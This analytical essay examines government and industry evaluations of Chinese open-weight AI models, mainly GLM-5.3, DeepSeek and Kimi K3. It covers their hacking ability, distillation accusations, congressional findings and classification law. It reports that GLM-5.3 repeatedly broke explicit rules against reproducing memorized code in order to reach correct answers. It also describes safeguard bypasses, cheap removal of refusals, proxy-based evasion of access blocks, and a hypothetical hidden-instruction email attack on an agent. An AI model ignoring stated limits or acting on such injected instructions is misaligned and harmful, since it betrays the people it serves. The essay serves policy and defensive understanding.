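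Two weeks gave defenders little time. Anthropic had introduced its Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, which gave access to trusted defenders but not the public. Fasano and colleagues write that the participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* calls Z.ai's restrictions temporary, unlike the permanent registration requirements OpenAI and Anthropic have for their strongest hacking models.

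Z.ai also said it had built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Downloaded copies of the model retain this training but don't include the screening and monitoring systems.

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*. All the improvement came from post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. In the card, Z.ai calls the hacking ability "emergent" and says it grew faster than expected. Z.ai must have expected some improvement, though, because Axios reported that it had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practice in controlled environments.

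CAISI measured what GLM-5.2 could do in July, but within weeks Z.ai had more than doubled the model's exploit-development score without building a new base model. Other organizations can also download GLM-5.2 and train it further, though few have Z.ai's expertise and computing power. A test of an open-weight model therefore estimates what people can do with it now, and they may later be able to make it do more.

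CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17, about three weeks after the planned release of the weights. It found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. On ExploitBench, the model averaged about 9.8 of 16 points, or 61%. That is slightly higher than the 57.2% CAISI had reported for Mythos Preview in July, but CAISI may have scored that model differently. Z.ai had reported a lower score for GLM-5.3, 54.4%, and the best-of-three rule probably explains part of the difference.

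### Tests by Japan's institute, Irregular and Anthropic

Japan's AI Safety Institute's first run understated GLM-5.3's ability. The model averaged 0.61 of 16 points, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2, but the institute found in the logs that GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything to the grading tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. After the institute changed three settings that control how the model receives its earlier reasoning and whether reasoning is switched on, GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34. GLM-5.2 averaged 3.37 when retested under the same conditions.

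With the new settings, GLM-5.3 reached the highest of the benchmark's five levels in eight tasks, including seven with arbitrary code execution. GLM-5.2 did not reach that level in any task, and Opus 4.8 reached it in one. The institute did not rerun Opus 4.8 with the new settings, which may have put that model at a disadvantage. However, even CAISI's higher score for Opus 4.8 is far below GLM-5.3's. GLM-5.3's run of all 41 tasks would have cost about $679 at listed prices, or less than $17 per task.

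If the institute had relied on its first run, it would have told defenders that the new model was less dangerous than the old one. Evaluators can easily make this mistake because a badly configured model and a weak model both get low scores. The institute warned that failing to find an ability under one set of conditions does not show that an open-weight model lacks it, since attackers can choose their own tools and settings.

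It also cautioned against reading too much into high scores. The test runs V8 alone, but an attacker would also have to get past a real browser's other protections. The flaws are also publicly known, so the model's training data may have included descriptions of them or even working exploits.

Irregular, a company that researches AI security, found strong evidence of this kind of memorization. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular hid flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, code the model had reconstructed from memory helped it. In separate tests, Irregular explicitly prohibited the model from reproducing memorized code, but the model repeatedly did so. Irregular had also seen closed models use memorized code, so memorization also inflates the scores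 of American models. Memorization is therefore a better reason to doubt the absolute scores than the ranking.

GLM-5.3's results on Irregular's main test are harder to explain by memorization. The test had 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents, in which the model had to choose a route through a simulated network and recover when something failed. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, though AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

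Anthropic's study was the most critical of Z.ai. In its simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, wrote that the model's exploit skills were close to those of Anthropic's restricted model.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, so it gains commercially if customers see open-weight models as dangerous and its own safeguards as effective. The findings about hacking ability don't rely on Anthropic's tests alone, since CAISI, the Japanese institute and Z.ai itself all measured high scores. Irregular's tests also support the claim that GLM-5.3's refusals are weak. The claim that the attacks never worked on Claude has less outside support. It also covers only the techniques Anthropic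 tried, and a company has the most opportunity to prepare its products for tests it designs itself.

### The lag in hacking ability

CAISI found GLM-5.2's hacking ability comparable to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall, so hacking was one of its stronger areas. Hacking had been among the weakest areas for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April.

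UK AISI reached a similar estimate with its own tests. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 was about level with the best models of four months earlier. In "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI therefore estimated that recent open-weight models lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

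DeepSeek V4 Pro does not fit that range well. It was five months behind on the short tasks, but in the simulated network it did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a frontier model for hacking even when new, so its lag there was longer than seven months. UK AISI gave the network results less weight because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

A lower price can partly make up for weaker skills. At the developers' advertised prices, an attempt at the network that used all 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, but repeated attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds.

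UK AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Judging by exploit development alone, GLM-5.3 came close within about four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag for the same model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Irregular's scenarios suggest a lag of about eight months, since Irregular first saw comparable results from GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

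The Chinese models seem to have caught up sooner in finding flaws, which defenders also need to do, than in exploiting them. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, but trailed both on ExploitBench. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities, while CAISI found it far behind them at building exploits.

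### From risks to users to risks to everyone else

CAISI's 2025 report on DeepSeek was mainly a warning to potential customers, who could avoid most of the problems it described by choosing another model.

That option does not protect anyone from an attacker who uses GLM-5.3. A hospital that has never installed a Chinese model can still be attacked with an exploit that one wrote. This danger also increases with the model's ability, whereas in 2025 CAISI gave DeepSeek's lack of ability as a reason not to use it. Both warnings can be correct, but the 2025 warning is relevant to choosing software, while the warning about attackers is relevant to protecting computers whatever software their owners choose.

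CAISI's emphasis changed because the models became better at hacking. DeepSeek's R1 was poor at it, so CAISI had little reason in 2025 to treat the model as a serious threat to people other than its users. By July 2026, Kimi K3 could occasionally complete a simulated attack on a company network. CAISI needed no new instructions to make the change, since its assignment had covered hacking from the start.

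The risks to users remained. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly broke explicit rules to reach correct answers, and advised companies to test how reliably the model follows restrictions before giving it more access. A company deciding whether to build an agent on Kimi K3 could learn from the joint report that the model was fairly good at attacking networks, but not how easily a malicious email could take over the agent.

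### Help for defenders or advertising for attackers

A government report on a model's hacking skills could lead criminals to that model. CAISI's report on GLM-5.3 added little to what criminals could already learn, because Z.ai had published its own ExploitBench and CyberGym scores five weeks earlier. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 added more, since Z.ai had reported no hacking results for that model, but favorable tests by Graphistry and Semgrep were in the news by June 25, three weeks before the report.

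The finding most useful to a criminal was probably that GLM-5.2 refused none of the exploit-development tasks, but anyone with a copy of the model could discover this by trying it. CAISI published scores and descriptions of its tests, but not the exploits the models wrote. Attackers had also started using open-weight models without help from these reports. The Japanese institute cites a reported case in which attackers installed one on cloud computers they had taken over.

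Defenders learn from these reports how urgent the problem is, but not much about what to fix, because an average score doesn't show which of a company's systems are exposed. The main practical lesson from ExploitBench is to install updates quickly, since the flaws it uses already have fixes but the models can still exploit them in unpatched software. UK AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards. An independent estimate of that lag helps defenders plan, even if it is uncertain by several months.

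The Japanese institute has proposed a more specific use for the results. When a new model exploits a flaw that earlier models could not, a company would check whether it runs the affected software, whether outsiders can reach it and whether the fix is in place. It would then combine the answers with existing ratings of how severe the flaw is and how likely attackers are to use it. Evaluators would have to publish results for individual flaws, which would also give attackers more information. The institute has not tested whether the method leads to better decisions.

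Defenders can also use the models. Z.ai launched a service called OpenVuln alongside GLM-5.3 to scan code for vulnerabilities, and *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) suggests that the model could be a cheaper way for companies to scan their code. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. Its chief, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that systems that stop one attack can stop many more. A critic named Papadatos considers this argument overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

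Papadatos's objection is a stronger argument against releasing such models than against reporting on them. Once the weights are public, withholding an evaluation gives slow-moving organizations less warning and does little to hinder attackers. Publishing earlier would help defenders more, but of the three reports, only the Kimi K3 report came out before the model's weights, by a few days at most.

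## The intelligence agencies' advisory and Congress's report with a classified annex

CAISI's reports describe tests it ran itself, but two publications from autumn 2026 depend partly on information the public cannot see. In September, three security agencies accused six Chinese developers of copying American models, and in November, two House committees reported on the use of PRC models in the US economy. The select committee on the CCP, which took part in the November report, had made some of the same accusations against DeepSeek in April 2025.

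### The accusations against six developers

The NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They made the accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (AA26-251A), an advisory they published on September 8, 2026, and marked for unrestricted sharing.

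To distill a model, a developer sends it many questions, saves the answers, discards the poor ones and trains its own model to imitate the rest. The answers are more useful if they include the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering, because the developer's model can then learn the steps as well as the result. The developer can also use the stronger model to grade the weaker one's work.

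| Developer | Period | American models | Alleged use or scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | from late 2024 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | reasoning, agent tasks and writing, for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | from mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | programming and mathematics; GPT-4o data for Kimi K2, Claude Fable 5 data for Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | late 2025 | Claude, GPT-5 | programming and customer service, for Qwen |
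| MiniMax | late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | reasoning and programming, for M2 |
| StepFun | late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT-5 family | programming and agent tasks, for Step 4 |
| Z.ai | by mid-2026 | Claude Opus, GPT-5.5 | billions of tokens |

The American companies restrict access by country. According to the agencies, the Chinese developers got around this by using "transfer stations", gray-market services that forward requests and hide their origin. They also used cloud providers and resellers whose systems strip out information about the user. To save money, teams shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk. If an American company blocked one route, software switched to another, and the developers checked the quality of the answers in case the company had started sending bad ones. MiniMax also tried to make Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, operate as if it were a MiniMax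 product.

The agencies also concluded that distillation was the core of the companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement" to it. They said DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training was misleading because it left out the cost of the copied data.

### What a reader can check

The advisory names specific companies, periods and models, so the accused companies can deny specific claims. But the entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot include no account records or sample exchanges, and their only footnote cites DeepSeek's own technical report for the cost figure.

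Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies list the models they say DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September. Even Claude 3.7 came out a month after R1. The agencies may have been counting later versions of R1 and V3 under the same names, but Sonnet 4.5 would still fall outside their dates. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can download without a disguised account. None of this refutes the main accusation, but it does suggest that nobody carefully checked the lists, which are the part of the advisory that outsiders can most easily verify.

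The claim about DeepSeek's costs is weaker than it looks. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Opus 4.1, one of the most expensive models on the list. At that price, ten billion tokens would cost $750,000, a modest addition to $5.6 million. The agencies' claim is stronger if it refers to the value of the data, since the answers reflect research that DeepSeek did not have to pay for.

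It is harder to judge whether distillation was the "core" of these companies' work. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so ten billion copied tokens would be less than 0.1% of the total. But a little well-chosen text can matter a great deal late in training, as Z.ai's gains from post-training GLM-5.3 suggest. In its own accusation in February 2026, Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, but attributed only about 150,000 to DeepSeek and most of the rest to MiniMax. These figures cover only Anthropic's models, but they make it doubtful that one description fits all six developers.

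The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". American intelligence analysts normally use "likely" for a probability of 55% to 80%. If the agencies followed that convention, they saw a 20% to 45% chance that the Chinese government did not know. Saying that the government knew of the campaigns is also a much weaker claim than saying it directed them, and the executive summary contains no evidence for either.

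Outsiders can rerun CAISI's public benchmarks on DeepSeek's weights, but these tests cannot show whether DeepSeek copied Claude, because the best evidence is in the American companies' server logs and perhaps in intercepted communications. The weights do provide some evidence. OpenAI told the select committee in 2025 that R1's reasoning and phrasing resembled those of OpenAI's models, but training on the many web pages that contain ChatGPT's text can also produce this resemblance.

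Other official and commercial sources support the accusation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covers an April memo from Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already accused Chinese companies. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes Kratsios's description of "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and the use of jailbreaks to expose proprietary information. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* reports that in July Kratsios accused Moonshot in particular of targeting Anthropic's Fable model. These statements agree, but they may all be based on logs from the same companies, which compete with the developers they accuse.

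### What the agencies ask of American companies

The agencies addressed the advisory to the companies whose models the Chinese developers allegedly copied, and recommended three steps.

The agencies want these companies to look for suspicious accounts. Warning signs include a new account that immediately uses its full allowance, or a personal subscription with the traffic of a large business. The agencies also want the companies to share what they find with cloud providers and API resellers, because a developer that spreads its requests over several services may look like an ordinary customer to each one.

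The remaining recommendation is to "subtly alter" the answers sent to suspected distillers, so that the copied data are less useful. A distiller whose account is blocked knows to open another one, but might not notice slightly worse answers. However, the agencies report that Chinese developers check for this. A company that misidentifies an account would also be secretly giving a paying customer worse answers. This could happen to researchers who run large benchmarks, since thousands of difficult questions from a new account look much like distillation.

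### Denials, and the case that distillation is ordinary

PC Gamer reports that China's embassy called the White House's April accusation of copying "pure slander". The Chinese government objected again in October, after the United States banned DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies, but its reply in the Associated Press' *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026) addresses the ban, not the accusation of copying.

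While Nature was reviewing DeepSeek's paper on R1, published in 2025, the company told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not added them deliberately. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not rule out that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's outputs. He thought it probably had not needed them, since other laboratories had obtained good results with DeepSeek's published method. That is evidence against the agencies' "core" claim about R1, but not about Kimi K3 or other models from 2026.

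Many researchers regard distillation as routine. Ritwik Gupta of the University of California, Berkeley, told the Financial Times in January 2025 that start-ups and academics very commonly trained models on the outputs of products such as ChatGPT. Gupta said it would not be surprising if DeepSeek had done the same. In 2023, Stanford researchers made their Alpaca model by training Meta's LLaMA on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. DeepSeek itself distilled R1 into smaller models and allows others to do the same.

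The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they object to doing it at scale, through disguised accounts and against the terms of use. The practice is common, which makes the accusation more believable and less shocking but does not excuse false identities. A breach of a company's terms is not automatically theft, though American politicians have preferred that word.

### The April 2025 report on DeepSeek

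The House Select Committee on China (2025), also called the select committee on the CCP, published its report on DeepSeek on April 16, 2025, five months before CAISI's evaluation. The report made four accusations, and later evidence on them varies.

The committee's accusation of censorship has held up best. The committee cited a finding that DeepSeek's chatbot altered or suppressed its answers on 85% of sensitive topics. That figure came from questions chosen to provoke censorship, so it is a poor measure of censorship in ordinary use. But later tests by CAISI, Pan and Xu, and others support the general accusation.

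The House Select Committee on China judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had distilled American models unlawfully. American executives had told the committee that they had "high confidence" in this. The committee also had a written statement from OpenAI that DeepSeek employees had got around its protections to extract reasoning, and had used its models to grade answers and filter training data. Three agencies backed this accusation in the 2026 advisory, but the advisory does not show whether they had evidence independent of OpenAI's.

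According to the committee, DeepSeek's app also sent Americans' data to China through systems connected to China Mobile, a state-owned telecom company. DeepSeek confirmed in its privacy policy that data went to China, and security researchers had found links to China Mobile in the login page's code. The committee conceded that the extent of the transmission was "unconfirmed". A week later, South Korea's privacy regulator announced that the app had sent users' prompts, without their consent, to a company affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's owner. That finding supports the general concern, but it involves a different Chinese company.

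The accusation about chips has gained the least support. The committee relied on an outside estimate that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips, half of them H20s. Owning H20s did not show that DeepSeek had broken the law, because Nvidia had designed them to comply with US export rules and the committee was still asking the government to restrict them. The committee also cited arrests in Singapore over alleged smuggling and a Commerce Department investigation, but neither had produced a finding against DeepSeek at the time. A later report covers how Chinese companies obtain chips and models, but it is not independent evidence because it comes from the same committee, the House Select Committee on China.

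Some of the committee's recommendations anticipated later government action. It wanted a federal agency, such as NIST, CISA or the NSA, to develop standards to protect American models from distillation. It also proposed banning PRC models from government procurement and devices. The House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) records that in October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's technology.

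### How the House committees investigated

The 2025 report had focused on one Chinese company and its app. For "Beijing's AI Playbook", dated November 20, 2026, the committees looked at American companies that had built Chinese weights into their own products. They started in April with letters to the rental platform Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, and added the delivery company DoorDash in July. In its letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cited a NIST publication dated September 30, 2025, the same date as CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation, and research by the security companies Cisco and CrowdStrike.

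All three companies handed over documents and briefed the committees' staff. The committees also received classified briefings, consulted American AI developers and held closed-door roundtables with federal agencies, industry and academics. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) lists the subjects as the models' origins, data and training, possible distillation, and how companies acquire them. The report is the work of the two Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino. Its public annexes cover Z.ai's connection with the Chinese military's cyber force and state support for Chinese developers. The classified annex follows them, so the public findings omit some of what the committees learned.

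### The five findings

The committees found that American companies widely use PRC models, but that this use is hard to track. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models. Airbnb runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so their use does not show up in sales figures. Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on one of Moonshot's, and the public learned this only after an outside programmer recognized the underlying model.

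The committees say the reasons for this use are commercial: the models are cheap, easy to adapt and close to the frontier, and the United States has no open-weight alternative that matches them on price and performance. In the ranking they consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. These two findings rest mostly on the companies' own disclosures and on public rankings, and there is little reason to doubt them.

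The finding on distillation depends on the September advisory, in which the agencies wrote that companies copied American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. In their foreword, the chairmen instead blamed the government itself, writing that "Beijing is using stolen intelligence to close the gap". In the same finding, the committees cite Forbes to say that American data companies sell Chinese laboratories about $500 million of training material a year. If that figure is right, Chinese laboratories get some of their American help through ordinary purchases.

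The committees also concluded that Beijing deliberately uses open-weight models to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. They quoted a directive from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and pointed to state investment in developers that lose money. Some new licenses already require large commercial users to negotiate terms. DoorDash's evidence only partly supports the committees' conclusion. The company had deployed 25 Chinese model families in uses that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but DoorDash told the committees it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

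The last finding is that the risks are growing. The committees reported that someone had cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. They also cited evidence that some Chinese models write less secure code when a request mentions a politically sensitive subject. Programming benchmarks could easily miss this weakness because they rarely mention subjects such as Tibet or Taiwan, but the evidence does not show that anyone planted it. The committees also found that a Chinese military cyber training facility had asked for DeepSeek in a July tender. The request shows that the military finds the model useful, but it does not make the copy on an American company's server more dangerous.

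The committees made more careful claims about data than the select committee had in 2025. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), they accepted that running a model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China.

### The attacks on South Korean banks

The chairmen presented a series of bank breaches in South Korea as an early warning. The breaches became public on September 30, 2026, about two weeks after CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reported that hackers had exposed the data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions, including Hana Bank, KB Kookmin Bank and Shinhan Bank. By mid-October the official count had risen to 16 financial companies and about 100,000 records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial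 firms, expose 100,000 records*).

CrowdStrike's analysis gives the most detailed account of the tools. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that the attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese program that automates the search for ways into a network, together with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. CrowdStrike thought the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker motivated by money, and did not describe the attack as a state operation.

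The case supports CAISI's warning that open-weight models can help attackers break into poorly defended networks. However, the attacker also used two American products, the model Grok 4.6 and Claude Code, so restricting Chinese models alone might not have prevented the attacks. It is unclear how much any of the models contributed compared with ARTEX or the attacker's own skill. The banks' defenses were also part of the problem. Park reports that regulators found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial companies they reviewed.

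### Recommendations on testing and sharing information

The committees made 12 recommendations. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), they include an American open-weight initiative, a ban on PRC models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and systematic evaluation of Chinese models. The committees also recommended an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would have shown Cursor's customers that Composer 2 came from a Moonshot model.

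Systematic evaluation would fill a gap. CAISI's published reports cover models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Alibaba's Qwen, which Airbnb uses for tens of thousands of conversations a day, appears only as a comparison in the censorship test of Kimi K2 Thinking. Evaluating DoorDash's 25 model families would be a much larger task than what CAISI has done so far. Companies like Airbnb would also need tests of their own modified versions.

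The committees made a separate group of recommendations on sharing threat information and strengthening defenses. The September advisory had asked AI companies to share evidence about suspected distillers. Customers of PRC models need different information, such as which versions write insecure code or are easy to hijack, and they can act on it only if they know which model they are using.

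## What was published, what was withheld and what the law allows

The House committees put part of their findings in a classified annex. CAISI's assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 mention no classified part, but CAISI withheld many of the questions and attacks it used to get the scores it published. Classification law allowed the government to publish the scores, and it might also have allowed officials to classify some of the attacks.

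### Results and test materials

CAISI's reports give scores, error margins, attack success rates and rankings. They also describe the set-up in enough detail for others to repeat most of the public tests. For GLM-5.2, CAISI listed the limits on messages and tokens, the types of chip and the compressed version of the weights it ran. It also printed the wording of one prompt, because the model's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without it.

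The table sorts the main omissions by whether the publisher acknowledged them.

| Subject | Published | Held back | How the omission is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (PortBench) | scores, short description | the programs and hidden test cases | CAISI calls the test non-public |
| Agent hijacking | success rates, number of attacks, where CAISI hid them | test scenarios, text of the attacks written for each model | CAISI calls the test private; the missing attack text is inferred |
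| Malicious hacking requests | compliance rates, general topics | the 30 requests, the name of the most effective jailbreak | CAISI calls the test private; the missing name is inferred |
| Sensitive biology | compliance rates, level of detail | the questions and their topics | CAISI calls the test private |
| Exploit development | scores, stages reached | the exploits the models wrote | inferred |
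| Advisory on distillation | companies, dates, American models | account records and any intelligence sources | inferred |
| House report | findings, two public annexes | classified annex | listed in the contents; its subject is not given |

CAISI seldom explains why it keeps a test private, and its reasons probably differ from test to test. Keeping PortBench private prevents developers from training models on its questions and has little to do with national security.

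CAISI names the general topics of the hacking requests, such as sabotage and getting around common defenses, but names no topics for the biology questions. The likely reason, which CAISI does not state, is that a list of questions the government considers sensitive would help someone looking for dangerous knowledge.

CAISI also has more working attacks than its reports suggest. After the hijacking competition, CAISI wrote that it would receive the data, including the attack strategies people submitted, and use them to improve its own tests.

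It is unclear whether the censorship results are missing because CAISI withheld them or because it stopped asking the questions. In August 2026, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the CCP, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick about CAISI's "refusal to publish" such findings, which implies that CAISI had new findings to publish. Khanna also asked whether CAISI would test future PRC models for propaganda and censorship.

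Information on military use is divided between public and classified documents. The House Homeland Security Committee's report has public annexes on Z.ai's military connection and on state support, which together take up about two pages, followed by a classified annex. The classified annex may contain more about the military, but that is a guess based on its position in the report and on the classified briefings the committees received.

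### What officials may classify

The rules come from the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which President Obama signed and which appears to be still in force. An official may classify new information only if it meets four conditions:

- The official has the authority to classify. The president, the vice president and designated agency heads have it, as do officials who have received it from them in writing.
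- The US government owns or controls the information, or the information was produced by or for the government.
- The information falls into one of eight categories, which include military plans, intelligence sources and weapons of mass destruction.
- The official can identify or describe the damage to national security that could reasonably be expected from an unauthorized disclosure.

Damage means harm to the national defense or foreign relations. Its expected severity determines the classification level: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

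Two of the categories could cover AI evaluations. One covers the weaknesses or abilities of systems, facilities, infrastructure and plans that bear on national security. The other covers scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security, and is broad enough to include most comparisons of American and Chinese AI.

Officials do not have to classify information that meets the conditions. The order tells them to leave information unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. If only a small part of a document is sensitive, they should put that part in a classified addendum whenever practicable and leave the rest open. The House report has a similar structure, although the order applies to the executive branch, not Congress.

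Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or mistakes, to restrain competition, or to prevent embarrassment to a person, organization or agency. The Commerce Department therefore could not lawfully have classified the finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its American counterpart merely because it was awkward for OpenAI or for the commerce secretary, who had declared that American AI dominates. The department also could not lawfully have classified information to spare DeepSeek embarrassment.

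This ban is hard to enforce from outside because an official with a bad motive can often also cite a security reason, and the public can't read the document to judge that reason. Employees with access can challenge a classification, and the order requires agencies to protect them from retribution.

If the British and American governments had agreed to keep the results of their joint report on Kimi K3 confidential, those results would have counted as foreign government information. The order presumes that unauthorized disclosure of such information causes damage, so an official would not have had to establish that independently.

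An agency can also keep a report from the public without classifying it, as the Commerce Department apparently did with its first tests of DeepSeek's R1. Anyone can request an unclassified document under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act has exemptions. Publication is much harder to reverse. An agency can reclassify officially released information only if its head approves in writing and the government can recover the information without drawing undue attention to it. The government could hardly recover a report that journalists around the world have already quoted.

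### Could the government have classified DeepSeek's hijacking rate?

CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were 12 times easier to hijack than those built on American frontier models. This finding is a good test of the rules because it concerns a security weakness in a foreign product that Americans also use.

The condition on authority would have been easy to meet. If CAISI's staff thought the result needed protection but lacked the power to classify it, they could have sent it to an agency with that power, which would have had 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

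The result also met the ownership condition, because CAISI had produced it. But the government did not own or control DeepSeek's weights. Classifying the result would have bound officials and contractors, but it would not have stopped a university researcher from downloading R1-0528, finding the same weakness and publishing it.

The category is open to argument. A hotel chain's booking assistant has little to do with national security, but an agent used by a defense contractor or a Chinese ministry could be relevant to it. The order does not restrict "systems" to American ones. CAISI had also written in its announcement that DeepSeek's security shortcomings might pose a risk to US national security, so the department would have had difficulty arguing that the subject was unrelated.

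The damage test is the main obstacle. One possible harm is that DeepSeek would learn of the weakness and fix it, closing a route that American intelligence agencies could have used. Another is that criminals would start attacking American companies that use the model. But nobody could learn how to carry out an attack from the number 12, and publishing it also warned those companies, which could then limit what their agents were allowed to do.

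An official could probably have written a justification for classifying the ratio, but it would have been weak, and the rule on significant doubt favors leaving the ratio unclassified. The case for classifying the text of a reliable attack would have been much stronger, especially if the attack worked on an agent the Chinese military used. The order also allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something new that meets the usual standards. A list matching particular attacks to particular Chinese government systems might qualify.

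### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The government has a separate procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for software flaws it discovers that others don't know about. If an agency such as the NSA finds a flaw in a widely used product, the government can either tell the manufacturer, which makes everyone's computers safer, or keep the flaw secret and use it to break into an adversary's systems. Several agencies decide together, and the National Security Council's staff coordinates the process so that no single agency controls the outcome.

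The White House explained the criteria in a statement reproduced in Lawfare's *Document*. They fall into four groups: defense; intelligence, law enforcement and operations; commerce; and international partnerships. There is no public sign that anyone put a CAISI finding through this process, but its questions are useful for examining the hijacking rate.

The defensive considerations favor disclosure. Americans were using DeepSeek's models, others could find the weakness by testing the weights, and users could reduce the danger themselves by restricting an agent's tools.

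The intelligence value is less clear. If a Chinese ministry used a DeepSeek agent to sort its email, an American agency could send a message with hidden instructions that made the agent forward confidential documents. The agency would lose that opportunity if the ministry read CAISI's report and took the agent off its email system.

But that agency would not have needed to keep the weakness secret. Attacks on robust models tend to work on weaker ones too, so an agency with a good attack on an American model might well have had one for DeepSeek. R1-0528 was also quickly becoming outdated, as DeepSeek had released V3.1 a month before CAISI's report.

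Publication helped American developers commercially and hurt DeepSeek, along with American companies that had built products on its models. Those companies lost some of their customers' trust but learned about a problem they needed to fix. Publication probably helped international partnerships, since allied governments and companies could download the same models and read the warning without a security clearance. It could also irritate the Chinese government, but Beijing already knew that Washington regarded DeepSeek as a rival.

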